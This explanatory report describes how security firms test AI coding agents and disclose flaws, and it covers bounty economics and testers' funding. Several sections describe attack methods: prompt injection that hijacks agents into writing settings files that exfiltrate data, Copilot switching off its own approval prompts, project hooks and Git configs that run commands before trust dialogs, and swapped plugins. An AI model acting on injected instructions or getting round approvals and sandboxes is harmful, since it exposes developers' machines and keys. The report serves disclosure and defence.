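# How security firms test AI coding tools and disclose the flaws they find

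## What is an AI coding tool, and what counts as a security flaw in one?

Google released Antigravity, a code editor in which an AI model can write, run and test software by itself, on November 18, 2025. The next day, the security firm Mindgard reported a serious flaw to Google. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reports that a malicious project could leave commands on the user's computer that ran every time the editor started, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it.

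An AI coding tool, such as Antigravity, is an editor, an editor extension or a command-line program in which a language model reads and changes code. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of these tools into generations. From about 2020 the tools suggested code as the programmer typed. From 2022 chat assistants wrote longer passages on request. Since about 2024 the tools have opened files, run commands and browsed the web themselves, and a tool that works through many such steps on its own is called a coding agent. This last change matters for security because a bad command may already have run by the time anybody reads it, whereas a bad suggestion has no effect until somebody accepts it.

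JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it reweighted the answers to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products. The shares below overlap because many developers use several tools.

| Tool | Vendor (maker) | Developers using it at work, May–July 2026 | Earlier share |
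|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 39% | 18% in January |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, owned by Microsoft | 21% | 29% a year before |
| Codex | OpenAI | 16% | 3% in January |
| Cursor | Cursor | 12% | 18% in January |
| OpenCode | open-source project | 7% | no figure |
| Antigravity | Google | 6% | about the same in January |

Activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, shows the same trend. Agents started 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) there in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to figures from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) that the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. The number of people using these tools is less certain. OpenAI's head of Codex put its weekly active users at 20 million in August, as Huxiu reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). But a matching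 internal figure that CNBC obtained also includes users of OpenAI's agents for general office work, so probably fewer than 20 million people use Codex to write software.

### One request, step by step

When a developer opens a project and types "fix the failing tests", those four words are a tiny part of what the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for OpenAI's Codex. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles one long text, the prompt. It contains OpenAI's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may ask for, such as a shell for running commands. The list also includes any tools the user has connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for linking agents to outside services and data. The harness then adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the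 user's own standing instructions (gathered from several places), the name of the current folder, and finally the typed request.

Some of this text comes from the project itself. Claude Code, for instance, loads a file named CLAUDE.md, in which a team records its conventions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This kind of file, called a rules file, comes with the project, so whoever writes the project also writes part of the prompt. Mindgard analyzed Antigravity's code and found that a project's rules ranked above the messages the developer typed into the chat.

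The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The model cannot open files or run commands itself, so its request is text that names a tool and fills in the details. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. For the failing tests, Anthropic's documentation lists the likely steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The order is not scripted, because the model chooses each tool based on everything in the prompt so far, including the previous tool's result. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer without requesting another tool. A single user request can involve hundreds of rounds.

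Each round, Codex resends the entire earlier prompt and adds new material at the end. A sentence the agent read in a project file in the third round is therefore still in the prompt in the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

The tool's approval settings apply after the model requests an action and before the harness carries it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness waits for the developer's approval before editing files or running shell commands. A looser mode allows edits without approval but still requires it for most commands. In recent versions, interactive sessions default to "auto" mode, where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. When Antigravity launched, its default setting let the agent decide whether a terminal command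 needed the developer's consent.

Once a command goes ahead, it ordinarily runs with the developer's permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could. On a typical work laptop, that includes access to private login keys and cloud passwords, and the right to change the company's code. John Cranney of the training firm Secure Code Warrior likewise told Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, that the tools "work within the privilege level of the developer executing them".

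### Why a patch does not remove prompt injection

All of this text reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the model will read so that it follows them as if they came from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may well comply. For a coding agent, the instructions could be hidden in a project's documentation, a code comment, a web page or a reply from a connected service.

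David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back to the 1990s. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to execute it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. No such fix exists for a language model, because it has no separate place for data and predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has.

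Prompts do have some structure. Codex labels every item with a role, from "system" down to "assistant", and the model is supposed to give higher roles more weight. Vendors also train models to prioritize genuine instructions and distrust commands that appear in documents. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, and David C recommends some of them. But following this ranking is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the model obeys it. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce results for six filters that try to detect injected instructions. The filters' reported failure rates were all below 12%, but they were between 78% and 93% against attackers who adapted their wording to the filter.

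The weakness appears in more than one product. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, put 314 hostile instructions into rules files, gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal programming tasks in five codebases, and logged the commands the tools ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. The tests used versions from 2025, so those rates are out of date. The more lasting result is that attacks worked at similar rates across programming languages, and that they worked in both products and with models from different companies. This is what one would expect if the cause lies in the design the tools share.

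A vendor can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty lines of code, but with prompt injection it can only limit what the injected instruction can do. GitHub Copilot, for example, used to be able to edit its own settings, including the one that turned off approval prompts. Maloyan and Namiot report that in August 2025 Microsoft changed the product so that only an explicit action by the user could switch that setting. Hidden text could still mislead the model, but it could no longer make the model turn off approval prompts. David C similarly advises designers to limit a language model's powers with conventional software, which enforces those limits regardless of the text the model receives. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges.

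### Approval prompts, workspace trust and the sandbox

Approval prompts are meant to stop unwanted actions, whatever their source. They work as long as the developer reads each one and understands what the command will do, which is hard to keep doing over dozens of prompts. They can also fail to prevent harm because the attack doesn't need a terminal command. Liu and colleagues found that an attack could succeed without terminal access by having the agent write hostile code into the project, which the developer would later run as part of normal work.

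Workspace trust applies earlier, when a developer opens an unfamiliar folder and the tool asks whether to trust it. This is meant to prevent a downloaded project from influencing the tool before anyone has vouched for it. The data company Snowflake says its coding tool, CoCo Desktop, keeps the project's rules files, connections to outside tools and automatic scripts off, and blocks the agent's access to the files, until the user agrees. Claude Code also shows a trust dialog, and asks separately about any MCP servers that a project includes. How much this protects users depends on what happens when they decline. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the editor on which Google built Antigravity, a user who declines can still do most things. Mindgard found that declining in Antigravity left the AI features permanently loading, so anyone who wanted to use the product had to agree.

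A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files an agent's commands can touch and which network addresses they can contact. It is meant to limit the damage when the other barriers have failed and a hostile command is running. The operating system enforces the limits, so clever wording can't change them. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also presents the method as a way to interrupt developers less often, since the tool can work freely inside boundaries fixed in advance. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network, because a hijacked agent could send private keys to an outsider over an open network, or use open file access to tamper with the system and escape the sandbox.

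A sandbox often covers only part of what a coding tool does. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, while the tool's own file functions, MCP servers and automatic scripts still run directly on the developer's machine. Similarly, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to the shell that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

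### What counts as a flaw

A security flaw, or vulnerability, in a coding tool is a weakness that lets someone do what the product's security rules should prevent. Usually one of the tool's barriers has failed, so that a command runs without a prompt although the settings require one, a project's files take effect before the developer has trusted the project, or a process escapes the sandbox. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder has malfunctioned, but this is a security flaw only if an outsider could cause it or the agent bypassed a limit in the process. Much also depends on the vendor, which writes the rules, and vendors and researchers regularly disagree about what a given product was supposed to prevent.

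News coverage often conflates flaws in a coding tool with flaws in the code it writes. A flaw in Cursor endangers the developer who uses it, whereas insecure code written with Cursor endangers whoever later uses the finished program. Insecure AI-generated code is common, and fixing the flaws in coding tools would not change that. ITWeb's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source applications, nine in ten of which had at least one vulnerability. It also cites a study in which 57% of the solutions by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, worked but only 11.8% were secure.

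Researchers also use AI to look for flaws in other software, such as browsers and operating systems. In that work, the AI model does the searching, and the flaws are in another product. It is easy to confuse this with testing AI coding tools because some firms do both, and may well use an AI system to look for flaws in an AI coding tool.

### The vocabulary of reports and disclosure

Researchers describe a flaw first by its effect. Remote code execution means an outsider can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. The OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) describes a case in which prompt injection got past Antigravity's restrictions through a file-search tool that did not check its input properly. Data exfiltration means sending a victim's files or credentials to an outsider. In November 2025, Google's list of known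 issues for Antigravity included the risk that untrusted content could lead the agent to leak files from the user's computer.

A researcher who finds such a flaw normally builds a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the flaw can be exploited, and sends it to the vendor. Many vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. In triage, the vendor makes a first decision on whether a report is valid, new, in scope and serious, and may reject it. Google at first rejected Mindgard's report to its programme, saying it already knew of the issue.

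If the vendor accepts the report and fixes the flaw, it may publish a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and names the version that repairs it. Amazon issued one in July 2025, after a hacker planted a destructive prompt in the official extension for its Q coding assistant. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier that security scanners use to warn people who run an affected version. CVE-2025-53773, for example, identifies a flaw that let Copilot turn off its own approval prompts. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, on which 9.0 and above is critical. When a vendor ships a repair with neither an advisory nor a CVE, researchers call it a silent fix, and users have no particular reason to update quickly.

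The researcher decides when to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the vendor privately and wait for a fix or an agreed deadline. The file-search flaw in Antigravity came out roughly this way, and Google had already patched it when the OECD recorded the case in April 2026. Full disclosure means publishing the details whether or not a fix exists, which warns users and attackers at the same time. Mindgard did this with an Antigravity flaw in November 2025, within a week of first reporting it to Google, when users had no patch to install.

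## Which companies test these tools, and who pays for the work?

Mindgard chose to test Antigravity without being hired by Google, and reported the flaw it found to Google's bounty programme. Its money comes from investors and from companies that pay it to test their own AI systems. Much of the public research on coding tools is done this way, by security firms that test well-known products for free and earn their money elsewhere.

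### Startups, larger firms and individuals

Many of the testers are startups. Novee sells penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a customer's systems, and uses AI software for most of the work. It raised $51.5 million in 2025, including $10 million in debt, according to SecurityWeek's *Novee Emerges From Stealth With $51.5 Million in Funding*. AIR sells a firewall for AI agents. It checks plugins, MCP servers and other add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks led AIR's funding, according to Salivio (2026) in *AIR launches AI firewall with USD $50 million backing*. Noma also sells security for AI agents, and Pillar Security, Manifold and Forever Security are other young firms in this field.

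Larger security companies look at coding tools alongside their main business. Check Point, known for its network firewalls, sells Lakera Red, a product for AI red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with permission or under a published policy. CybersecTools' *Top Alternatives to Mindgard AI Security Testing Solution* lists Lakera Red among Mindgard's rivals. Snyk sells tools that scan developers' code for flaws, and Wiz protects companies' cloud systems. In June 2026 Cymulate, which simulates attacks to test its customers' defences, reported one class of flaw in tools from four vendors, according to The Hacker News (2026).

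A few well-known researchers publish under their own names. Johann Rehberger writes up flaws on a personal blog. Ari Marzouk published "IDEsaster", a collection of more than 30 flaws in AI code editors that led to 24 CVEs. Marzouk is only loosely independent. According to the notes for Resilient Cyber's podcast episode *Exploiting AI IDEs*, he worked in Israeli military intelligence, at the spyware maker NSO Group and at Salesforce before taking a job at Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, one of the tools his research covers.

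### Mindgard

Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University in England, founded Mindgard in 2022 to commercialise more than a decade of the university's research on attacks against AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026). Lancaster University's *Mindgard Spinout* also names a colleague, Neeraj Suri, as co-founder. The venture firms IQ Capital and Lakestar invested the first £3 million, and an $8 million round followed. In August 2026 Album VC led a $30 million round, which Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* ranks among the largest of its kind for a UK-based security company. Garraghan is now chief science officer, and James Brear runs the company, which has headquarters in London and Boston.

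Aaron Portnoy, who wrote up Mindgard's dispute with Cursor, joined Mindgard in 2025 as head of research. According to Mindgard, Portnoy had earlier run the Zero Day Initiative, which buys unpublished flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors. Portnoy also designed and judged the first six rounds of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for breaking into products, and co-founded Exodus Intelligence, which sold research on flaws that had no fix yet. By June 2026, the programme for a conference talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *The Emperor's New Guardrails* (2026), listed Portnoy as chief product officer, so the person who publishes Mindgard's most prominent findings is also in charge of its products.

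### What customers buy

Mindgard sells software with three main functions, which UKTN's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises £22m to scale AI security platform* (2026) summarises. It finds the AI systems in use inside a company, including those staff adopted without telling anyone ("shadow AI"). It attacks those systems automatically and repeatedly. Its runtime protection monitors systems in use and responds to attacks as they happen. Customers can also subscribe to a human specialist's time or have a Mindgard partner firm test their systems by hand.

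In its *Master Services Agreement*, Mindgard defines red teaming as controlled testing of a customer's AI systems, using authorised techniques within an agreed scope. The customer picks the target, sets the limits and usually keeps the results private. In unpaid research, the firm picks the target and normally tests a copy installed on its own machine. Any permission comes from the vendor's published bounty or disclosure policy. The firm may publish its findings unless it has agreed to programme terms that restrict publication.

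The two activities also reach different companies. SiliconANGLE lists Mindgard's customers as large businesses and "AI innovators" in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, digital services, semiconductors and healthcare. Most of these sectors use AI products made by other companies, and publishing a flaw in Cursor or Antigravity is a good way to get their attention.

Mindgard's unpaid work also improves the platform it sells. Its published findings go into a private knowledge base behind the platform, according to FinTech Global's *Mindgard raises $30m to tackle AI security risks*. Mindgard's formal notice of the Antigravity flaw, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), credits the discovery to its team "leveraging Mindgard technology". The finding therefore also advertises the product, though it is unclear from the notice how much the software contributed.

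### Bounties and fees

Several vendors pay outside researchers through bug bounties and publish their rates. GitHub cut its public rates by at least half on July 27, 2026 and moved its best payments to an invitation-only tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* describes two OpenAI programmes, one for security flaws and another for harmful behaviour by its AI products. Google set up a programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the top reward as $20,000, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives a maximum of $30,000 for outstanding reports.

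Prices for hired testing are harder to find. Mindgard quotes prices only on request, according to CloudTweaks' directory entry *Mindgard*. AWS Marketplace's *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* lists the red-teaming product of Protect AI, a competitor, at $1 for twelve months, which must be a placeholder. Some consultancies publish rates. The British firm Razorthorn lists a day rate for AI red teaming in its *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025), a price list for public bodies. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* and TrustedSec give typical totals for security tests that are not specific to AI.

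| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| GitHub bounty, high severity | $5,000 (previously $10,000–$20,000) |
| GitHub bounty, critical | $10,000 (previously $20,000–$30,000 or more) |
| GitHub bounty, critical, invitation-only tier | $30,000 or more |
| OpenAI safety bounty, including agents | up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI security bounty | up to $100,000 |
| Google AI bounty | up to $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |
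| Razorthorn, AI red teaming | £1,000–£1,350 per consultant per day |
| Average penetration test (Synack) | about $18,300 |
| Red-team exercise at a mid-size company (TrustedSec) | $40,000–$80,000 |

GitHub's $10,000 bounty for a critical flaw is worth about £7,400, or between five and seven days of a Razorthorn consultant's time. The consultant gets paid even if the test finds nothing, while a bounty hunter gets paid only for a flaw that nobody else has reported and that the vendor agrees counts. Duplicates have become a serious risk. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google puts them at 15 times the 2023 number and attributes the growth to researchers' use of AI.

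Total bounty payments are also modest. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for vendors, counted $81 million in payments in the year to June 2025, or almost $42,000 per active programme, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. That average is roughly the price of one low-end red-team exercise. By October 2025 Google had paid outsiders a little over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, while it paid more than $17 million across all products in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

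Which flaws a vendor pays for matters as much as how much it pays. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of prompt injection by outsiders and of data exfiltration, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google left prompt injections out of its AI programme. According to Channel 24's *Пользователи сами виноваты* (2026), Google also stopped accepting product reports in its open-source software bounty on October 1, 2026, blaming a flood of invalid automated submissions, and Intel ended cash rewards in September.

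Bounties could not support a company like Mindgard, which says it has disclosed more than 150 flaws. Even if each had earned GitHub's current rate for a critical flaw, the total would be about $1.5 million, a twentieth of what Mindgard raised in August 2026. The publicity is probably worth more. SiliconANGLE's article on the funding mentions the flaws in Cursor, Antigravity and ChatGPT, and one of Mindgard's investors posted *Google's Hot New AI Coding Tool Was Hacked A Day After Launch* (2025) on its own news page. Novee also benefits from publicity. The Hacker News gave it a 2026 industry award, and the award page lists the flaws Novee found in Google's Gemini CLI and in Cursor as evidence of its quality, citing The Hacker News' own coverage of them.

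### Does the sales motive distort the findings?

A firm that sells protection benefits when potential customers are worried. Critics can point to cases where firms gave flaws dramatic names, chose the severity ratings for their own findings, or sold the remedies.

A catchy name for a flaw is weak evidence of a sales motive. "IDEsaster" is a catchy name, but Marzouk had a salaried job at Microsoft and no testing firm to promote. Researchers also want attention for other reasons, such as getting a vendor to act.

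The claims about severity are a better reason for suspicion. Both the figure of 150 flaws and the description "high-impact" come from Mindgard. The organisation that issues a CVE, often the vendor, normally supplies a severity score that readers can compare with the finder's. The flaw in Cursor that Mindgard published in July 2026 had no CVE. It let a malicious project run code on a Windows computer as soon as the developer opened the folder. Cursor replied that the report fell outside its bounty programme. Cymulate had already reported the same class of flaw to several vendors, whose ratings varied widely. GitHub paid a bounty and then downgraded the report to low severity, Google accepted its report as valid, and OpenAI closed the one about Codex as not applicable.

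Some firms that find flaws also sell tools for fixing them. In November 2026 Mindgard (2026) announced that its platform could send findings, with suggested code changes and blocking rules, to the AI agents that defend a customer's systems. Novee launched a similar service for developers in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Novee debuts Agentic Fix, pushing pentest findings into Claude, Copilot and Cursor* (2026). Novee has found flaws in Cursor and also delivers fixes through it. The advice in the published research is often free to follow, though. In *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard told companies to use controls that come with Windows, and individuals to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine.

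The researchers' main defence is that they publish demonstrations others can repeat. HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's Cursor report, and since it runs Cursor's bounty programme, it had no reason to favour Mindgard. Cymulate, which competes for some of the same customers, found closely related behaviour in Cursor's command-line tool. Together, these findings are good evidence that the flaw was real.

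A demonstration is weaker evidence of how many people a flaw endangers, and Mindgard's account was less precise on this point. In its post, Mindgard gives the number of new Cursor versions since the first report as more than 197 in one passage and more than 70 in another. Garraghan told The Hacker News that the newest version Mindgard had checked dated from April, although Cursor had released a later one on July 10, four days before publication. Mindgard also never tested whether Cursor's workspace trust setting blocks the attack, as Cursor says it does. A hired tester would probably have to answer these questions before the customer accepted the work.

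Vendors have a stake too, because they write the scope of their bounty programmes, judge the reports and pay for the ones they accept. A narrow definition of a flaw saves them money and embarrassment. Cursor argued that customers are responsible for the projects they choose to open, which is a defensible position but also the one that costs Cursor least. Cursor did admit that it had failed to keep Mindgard informed. Since both sides have an interest in how serious a flaw appears, it is safest to give most weight to findings that a third party has reproduced.

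### Who owns the testers

Larger companies are quickly buying these firms. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, which attacks AI models and agents to find their flaws, and Fiddler, which monitors what agents do (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, 2026). The reported prices were about $95 million and $400 million (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). Recommendations based on Dreadnode's results will feed into one of CrowdStrike's protection products. Palo Alto Networks has bought Protect AI, and Cato Networks has bought Aim Security (Globes, *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis*, 2026). Because these buyers sell security, the deals give the testers more remedies to sell but no coding tool to defend.

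Investment by AI developers raises a different concern, since a tester may be slower to embarrass a company that funds it. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) reports that RunSybil, whose AI agents hack companies' software to find weaknesses, raised $40 million in a round that included the Anthology Fund, a venture of Anthropic and Menlo Ventures. One investor among several has limited influence, but a full owner has much more. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, has signed a letter of intent to buy Aisle, a Prague firm that uses AI to find flaws in software, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*.

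Wiz is the clearest case, because its owner makes coding tools. Google agreed to pay $32 billion in cash for it (Google, 2025) and announced on March 11, 2026 that the purchase was complete (Google, 2026). Wiz keeps its brand and its commitment to protect customers on every company's cloud, but it is now part of Google Cloud. When Wiz reports a flaw in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, it is criticising a competitor of its owner, though readers can check the claim by repeating the demonstration. If Wiz finds a flaw in Google's Antigravity and Google repairs it without an advisory, people outside the company may never find out.

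## How can an outsider's file or plugin take over a developer's machine?

An outsider who wants to attack a developer through an AI coding tool first has to put something where the tool will pick it up. This could be a project the developer downloads, a plugin the tool installs, or a bug report an agent reads on a public website. Researchers published dozens of such attacks in 2025 and 2026, and most fall into five groups according to which barrier failed.

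| Group | What the outsider controls | Barrier that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions plus ordinary editor features | Text that the model reads | Approval prompts |
| Project settings that run commands | Settings stored in a project | Workspace trust |
| Swapped plugins | The source code behind a plugin | Pinning to a reviewed version |
| Agents in automated build systems | A public bug report or proposed change | The harness's checks on commands, files and output |
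| Sandbox escape through a trusted program | Text that the model reads | The sandbox |

The groups overlap, because a single attack can get past more than one barrier.

### Hidden instructions plus ordinary editor features

The broadest study of this group is IDEsaster, which Ari Marzouk published in December 2025 after six months of work on AI code editors and the assistants that plug into them. (Programmers call a full-featured editor an IDE.) IDEsaster covers more than 30 flaws and 24 CVEs. The flaws affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. Several of the attacks worked on every product Marzouk tested, which he told The Hacker News was the most surprising result.

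Each attack had three steps. First, prompt injection hijacked the agent, for instance through characters that the model can read but a person cannot see. The agent then used a tool that needed no approval, usually one for reading or writing files. Finally, the file it had written triggered an ordinary editor feature that did something the agent could not have done without approval, such as starting a program or contacting an outside server.

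Earlier attacks had mostly targeted the agent's own configuration or a badly written tool. Marzouk instead used features that editors had offered for years. In one attack, the agent read a sensitive file, then wrote a second file that made the editor send the stolen data to the attacker's server. In another, the agent changed a settings file so that the editor ran the attacker's program in place of the one it normally starts for a routine job.

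The attacks on settings files depended on the agent being able to write files in the project folder without asking. The products allowed this by default, which seems reasonable because an agent that asked before every edit would be tiresome to use. But changing a settings file could have the same effect as running a command, and only the command required approval. Marzouk's explanation is that vendors left the underlying editor out of their threat model (their picture of what an attacker could use) because its features had been around for so long that they seemed safe.

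The total of 30 overstates the number of separate mistakes. The three attacks that The Hacker News describes in detail each worked on three to six products and together account for 14 cases. The study is therefore better evidence that the vendors shared a design than that any one product had many errors.

Anthropic responded to the attacks on Claude Code with a security warning. Marzouk's attacks had shown that Copilot could change sensitive settings files without approval, so Microsoft made it ask for confirmation first. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by the pseudonymous researcher ahacker1, describes how this confirmation failed. The researcher had found an earlier prompt injection flaw in Copilot and asked the security company Hacktron to look for a way around Microsoft's fix. Hacktron found that the check before an edit examined only part of what the edit would do, so Copilot could still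 change a sensitive file without asking.

A stricter fix would take the decision away from both the agent and the user. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using the operating system to block an agent's writes to configuration files, wherever they are. Marzouk advises developers to use AI editors only on projects they trust, which is hard for anyone whose job involves reading other people's code.

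### Project settings that run commands

A project can include settings files that the coding tool loads when the developer opens the folder. Some of these settings specify commands to run, so attacks in this group don't need prompt injection. Workspace trust should keep those settings inactive until the developer agrees.

Check Point found three ways around this in Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) traces all three to a settings file that teams store in a project so everyone has the same configuration. Anyone who can change the project can change that file.

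The researchers began with hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as tidying up code after each edit. They made a test project with a hook that opened the Calculator program. When Claude Code showed its trust dialog, the text said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers agreed, expecting the usual second prompt before any command ran, but Calculator opened immediately. Anthropic's fix, in August 2025, was a more explicit warning in the dialog, which helps only if the developer reads it and judges the project correctly.

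The clearer warning made it harder to trick people into agreeing, so the researchers looked for a way to bypass the dialog. Claude Code had settings that approve MCP servers in advance, to save teams from confirming each one. A project's own settings file could switch them on, so a malicious project could approve its own servers. Starting a server runs a command, and in the test the Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before anyone had answered it. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no MCP server starts before the user approves it, regardless of the project's settings. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-59536.

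The third flaw exposed the developer's API key, the secret code used to identify and bill an Anthropic account. A project setting controlled the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, and each request contained the key. Claude Code started sending these requests before the developer had answered the trust dialog, so a hostile project could send the key to an attacker's server as soon as the developer started Claude Code in the project's folder.

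A stolen key could expose a whole team's stored files, because Anthropic lets keys in the same group of accounts share them. Anthropic blocks downloads of files that people have uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around the block by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy. Anthropic fixed the key leak by holding back all requests until the user accepts the trust dialog.

Anthropic fixed the hooks flaw in 36 days, the MCP flaw in 19 and the key leak in 61. Check Point published its report in February 2026, after all three fixes. The fixes for the MCP flaw and the key leak only changed the order of events, but they are stronger than the new warning because they work even if the developer never reads the dialog.

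### The same problem in Git

Git, the program most software projects use to record changes, has some settings that name commands for it to run during routine work. Coding agents call Git in the background, often at startup, to find out which version of the project they are in and which files have changed. If an attacker has put a command in the project's Git settings, that background call runs it.

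In September 2026 the security firm Manifold reported eight such flaws in seven command-line agents and named them GitSpawn. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the command ran with the developer's permissions, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In some agents it ran before the developer had accepted the trust prompt.

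Fixes had shipped for the open-source agent goose, for Claude Code and for Cursor. Four of the eight flaws were still open when Manifold retested on September 1, the day before The Hacker News published its article. These flaws, in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second part of Claude Code, let a hostile project run commands on the developer's machine. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same class of flaw in Codex on the same day and credited three unrelated research groups. That so many groups found it independently suggests it was not hard to find.

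The risk is narrower than in Check Point's cases, though, because cloning a project, the usual way of downloading one from a site such as GitHub, does not copy its Git settings. The project has to arrive as a complete folder, for instance in a shared archive or on a USB stick. Only one of Manifold's findings, the one in goose, had a severity score, which was 7.0, well below critical.

These flaws also come back after a fix. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running a Git command before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Manifold found the same startup behaviour in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it again within a few releases. In August, Manifold published a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent. The agent could run a project's commands before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. Infosecurity Magazine's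 *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that within three days Cursor stopped the agent from running commands before the prompt.

*DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), from the software hosting company GitLab, describes a critical flaw in a program for developers who work with AI assistants. The program blocked four risky Git features each time it called Git, but left open a fifth that was named in a comment in its source code. An attacker could use the fifth to run code when a developer looked at the changes in a file. The makers have since released a fix. GitLab's researchers found the same class of flaw in several widely used coding agents and concluded that each tool tends to block only the feature behind its own last incident. They recommend overriding every risky setting on every call to Git.

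### Plugins that change after review

Developers can extend a coding agent with plugins, which they install from online catalogues called marketplaces. A plugin has the same access as the agent, so a malicious one can do whatever the developer can. Marketplaces guard against this by pinning. A reviewer checks one version of the plugin's code, and the marketplace records that version's fingerprint, a 40-character string that identifies it. The agent should install only this version, even if the plugin's owner later changes the code.

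In September 2026 AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that pinning a plugin to a reviewed version did not work in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agents requested the pinned version from Git but did not check what Git returned. Git can interpret such a request in more than one way, and whoever controls the plugin's code repository can influence the result. An attacker could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version.

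*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line code fix. After downloading the plugin, the agent checks which version it has and stops if that doesn't match the pinned version. Without this check, pinning doesn't protect against tampering during delivery, which is its purpose. The agent has to do the check itself. A marketplace can reject some risky plugin sources, but it doesn't control the download, which happens on the developer's machine.

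AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the swapped code can reach people who installed the plugin long ago. The attacker needs control of a plugin that people already use, and AIR describes two ways to get it. One is to publish a useful plugin and make it malicious later. AIR had already tested the first step by building a skill (a package of instructions for an agent) that spread to more than 26,000 agents. The other is to take over someone else's repository. In earlier research called SkillJacking, AIR counted 925 skills with hijacked repositories, in use by 134,000 agents.

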